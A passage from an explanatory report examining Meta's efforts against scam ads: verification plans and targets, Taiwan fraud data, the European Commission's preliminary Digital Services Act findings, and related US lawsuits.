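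Losses in Taiwan seem to have fallen too. 聯合新聞網's *Meta 公布2026上半年在台打詐成果* (2026) reports that Meta removed over 3.1 million scam ads there between January and mid-July 2026. In official data on telephone and online fraud, cases were 43% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses were 71% lower. Two months may not be representative, and the data include fraud unrelated to Meta, but they are still better evidence of a drop in victims than the number of removed ads is.

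Meta knew that verifying every advertiser would reduce scams. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of its revenue from blocking unverified advertisers. It planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but cancelled the announcement. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulators and said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best with other tools.

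Meta wants verified advertisers to account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. The Record reported that Meta said the other 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as "local ice cream shops". The target is an improvement, but it measures revenue rather than advertisers or scams. On 2025 revenue, the unverified 10% would be about $20 billion, more than Meta estimated it earned from ads for scams and banned goods in 2024. Whether the target protects users depends on how well Meta identifies the risky advertisers within that 10%.

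### Findings by December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, millions of deceptive ads had been seen billions of times in the EU. This supports the claim that the problem was large but doesn't confirm Meta's internal estimate that users worldwide were shown 15 billion scam ads a day.

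The Commission said the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). It also found that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, and that users lacked adequate tools for reporting them. The inadequate reporting tools are another reason to be cautious about the 92% and the fall in user reports. According to Fakti.bg's *EC*, the European consumer organisation BEUC said groups in its network had found that Meta rejected nearly 43% of reports of illegal ads.

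Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Stone responded, "We flat out reject this," and pointed to the 159 million removals and the 92% figure. In a statement quoted in WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, Meta also said that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, and that it works with the police and uses advertiser verification. These efforts are real, but none of the figures measures how many scam ads people still saw, which was the Commission's point.

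Meta can contest the findings before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide revenue, which would be over $12 billion based on 2025 figures. That is far more than the $1 billion in penalties Meta had expected, and more than it reportedly earned in a year from higher-risk scam ads.

American courts had mostly dealt with narrower legal questions. In one case over investment scams, a judge at first refused to dismiss the claims early. The judge said Meta's AI tools might have played too large a part in creating the ads for Meta to rely on Section 230, the law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what others post. The judge later dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*. In August 2026, a California judge dismissed a suit over similar ads but let the plaintiffs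 amend it once more (Price, 2026, *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again*). These dismissals don't show that Reuters' account of the documents was wrong.

The Consumer Federation of America's suit bears more directly on metrics, because it accuses Meta of overstating its efforts against scams and omitting information about how safe its platforms were. Meta might answer as it did in a separate scam-ad case. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta argued that its terms of service did not promise the "impossible task" of preventing users from ever seeing misleading content. No platform could keep such a promise, but Meta could publish an estimate of how many scam ads its users see.
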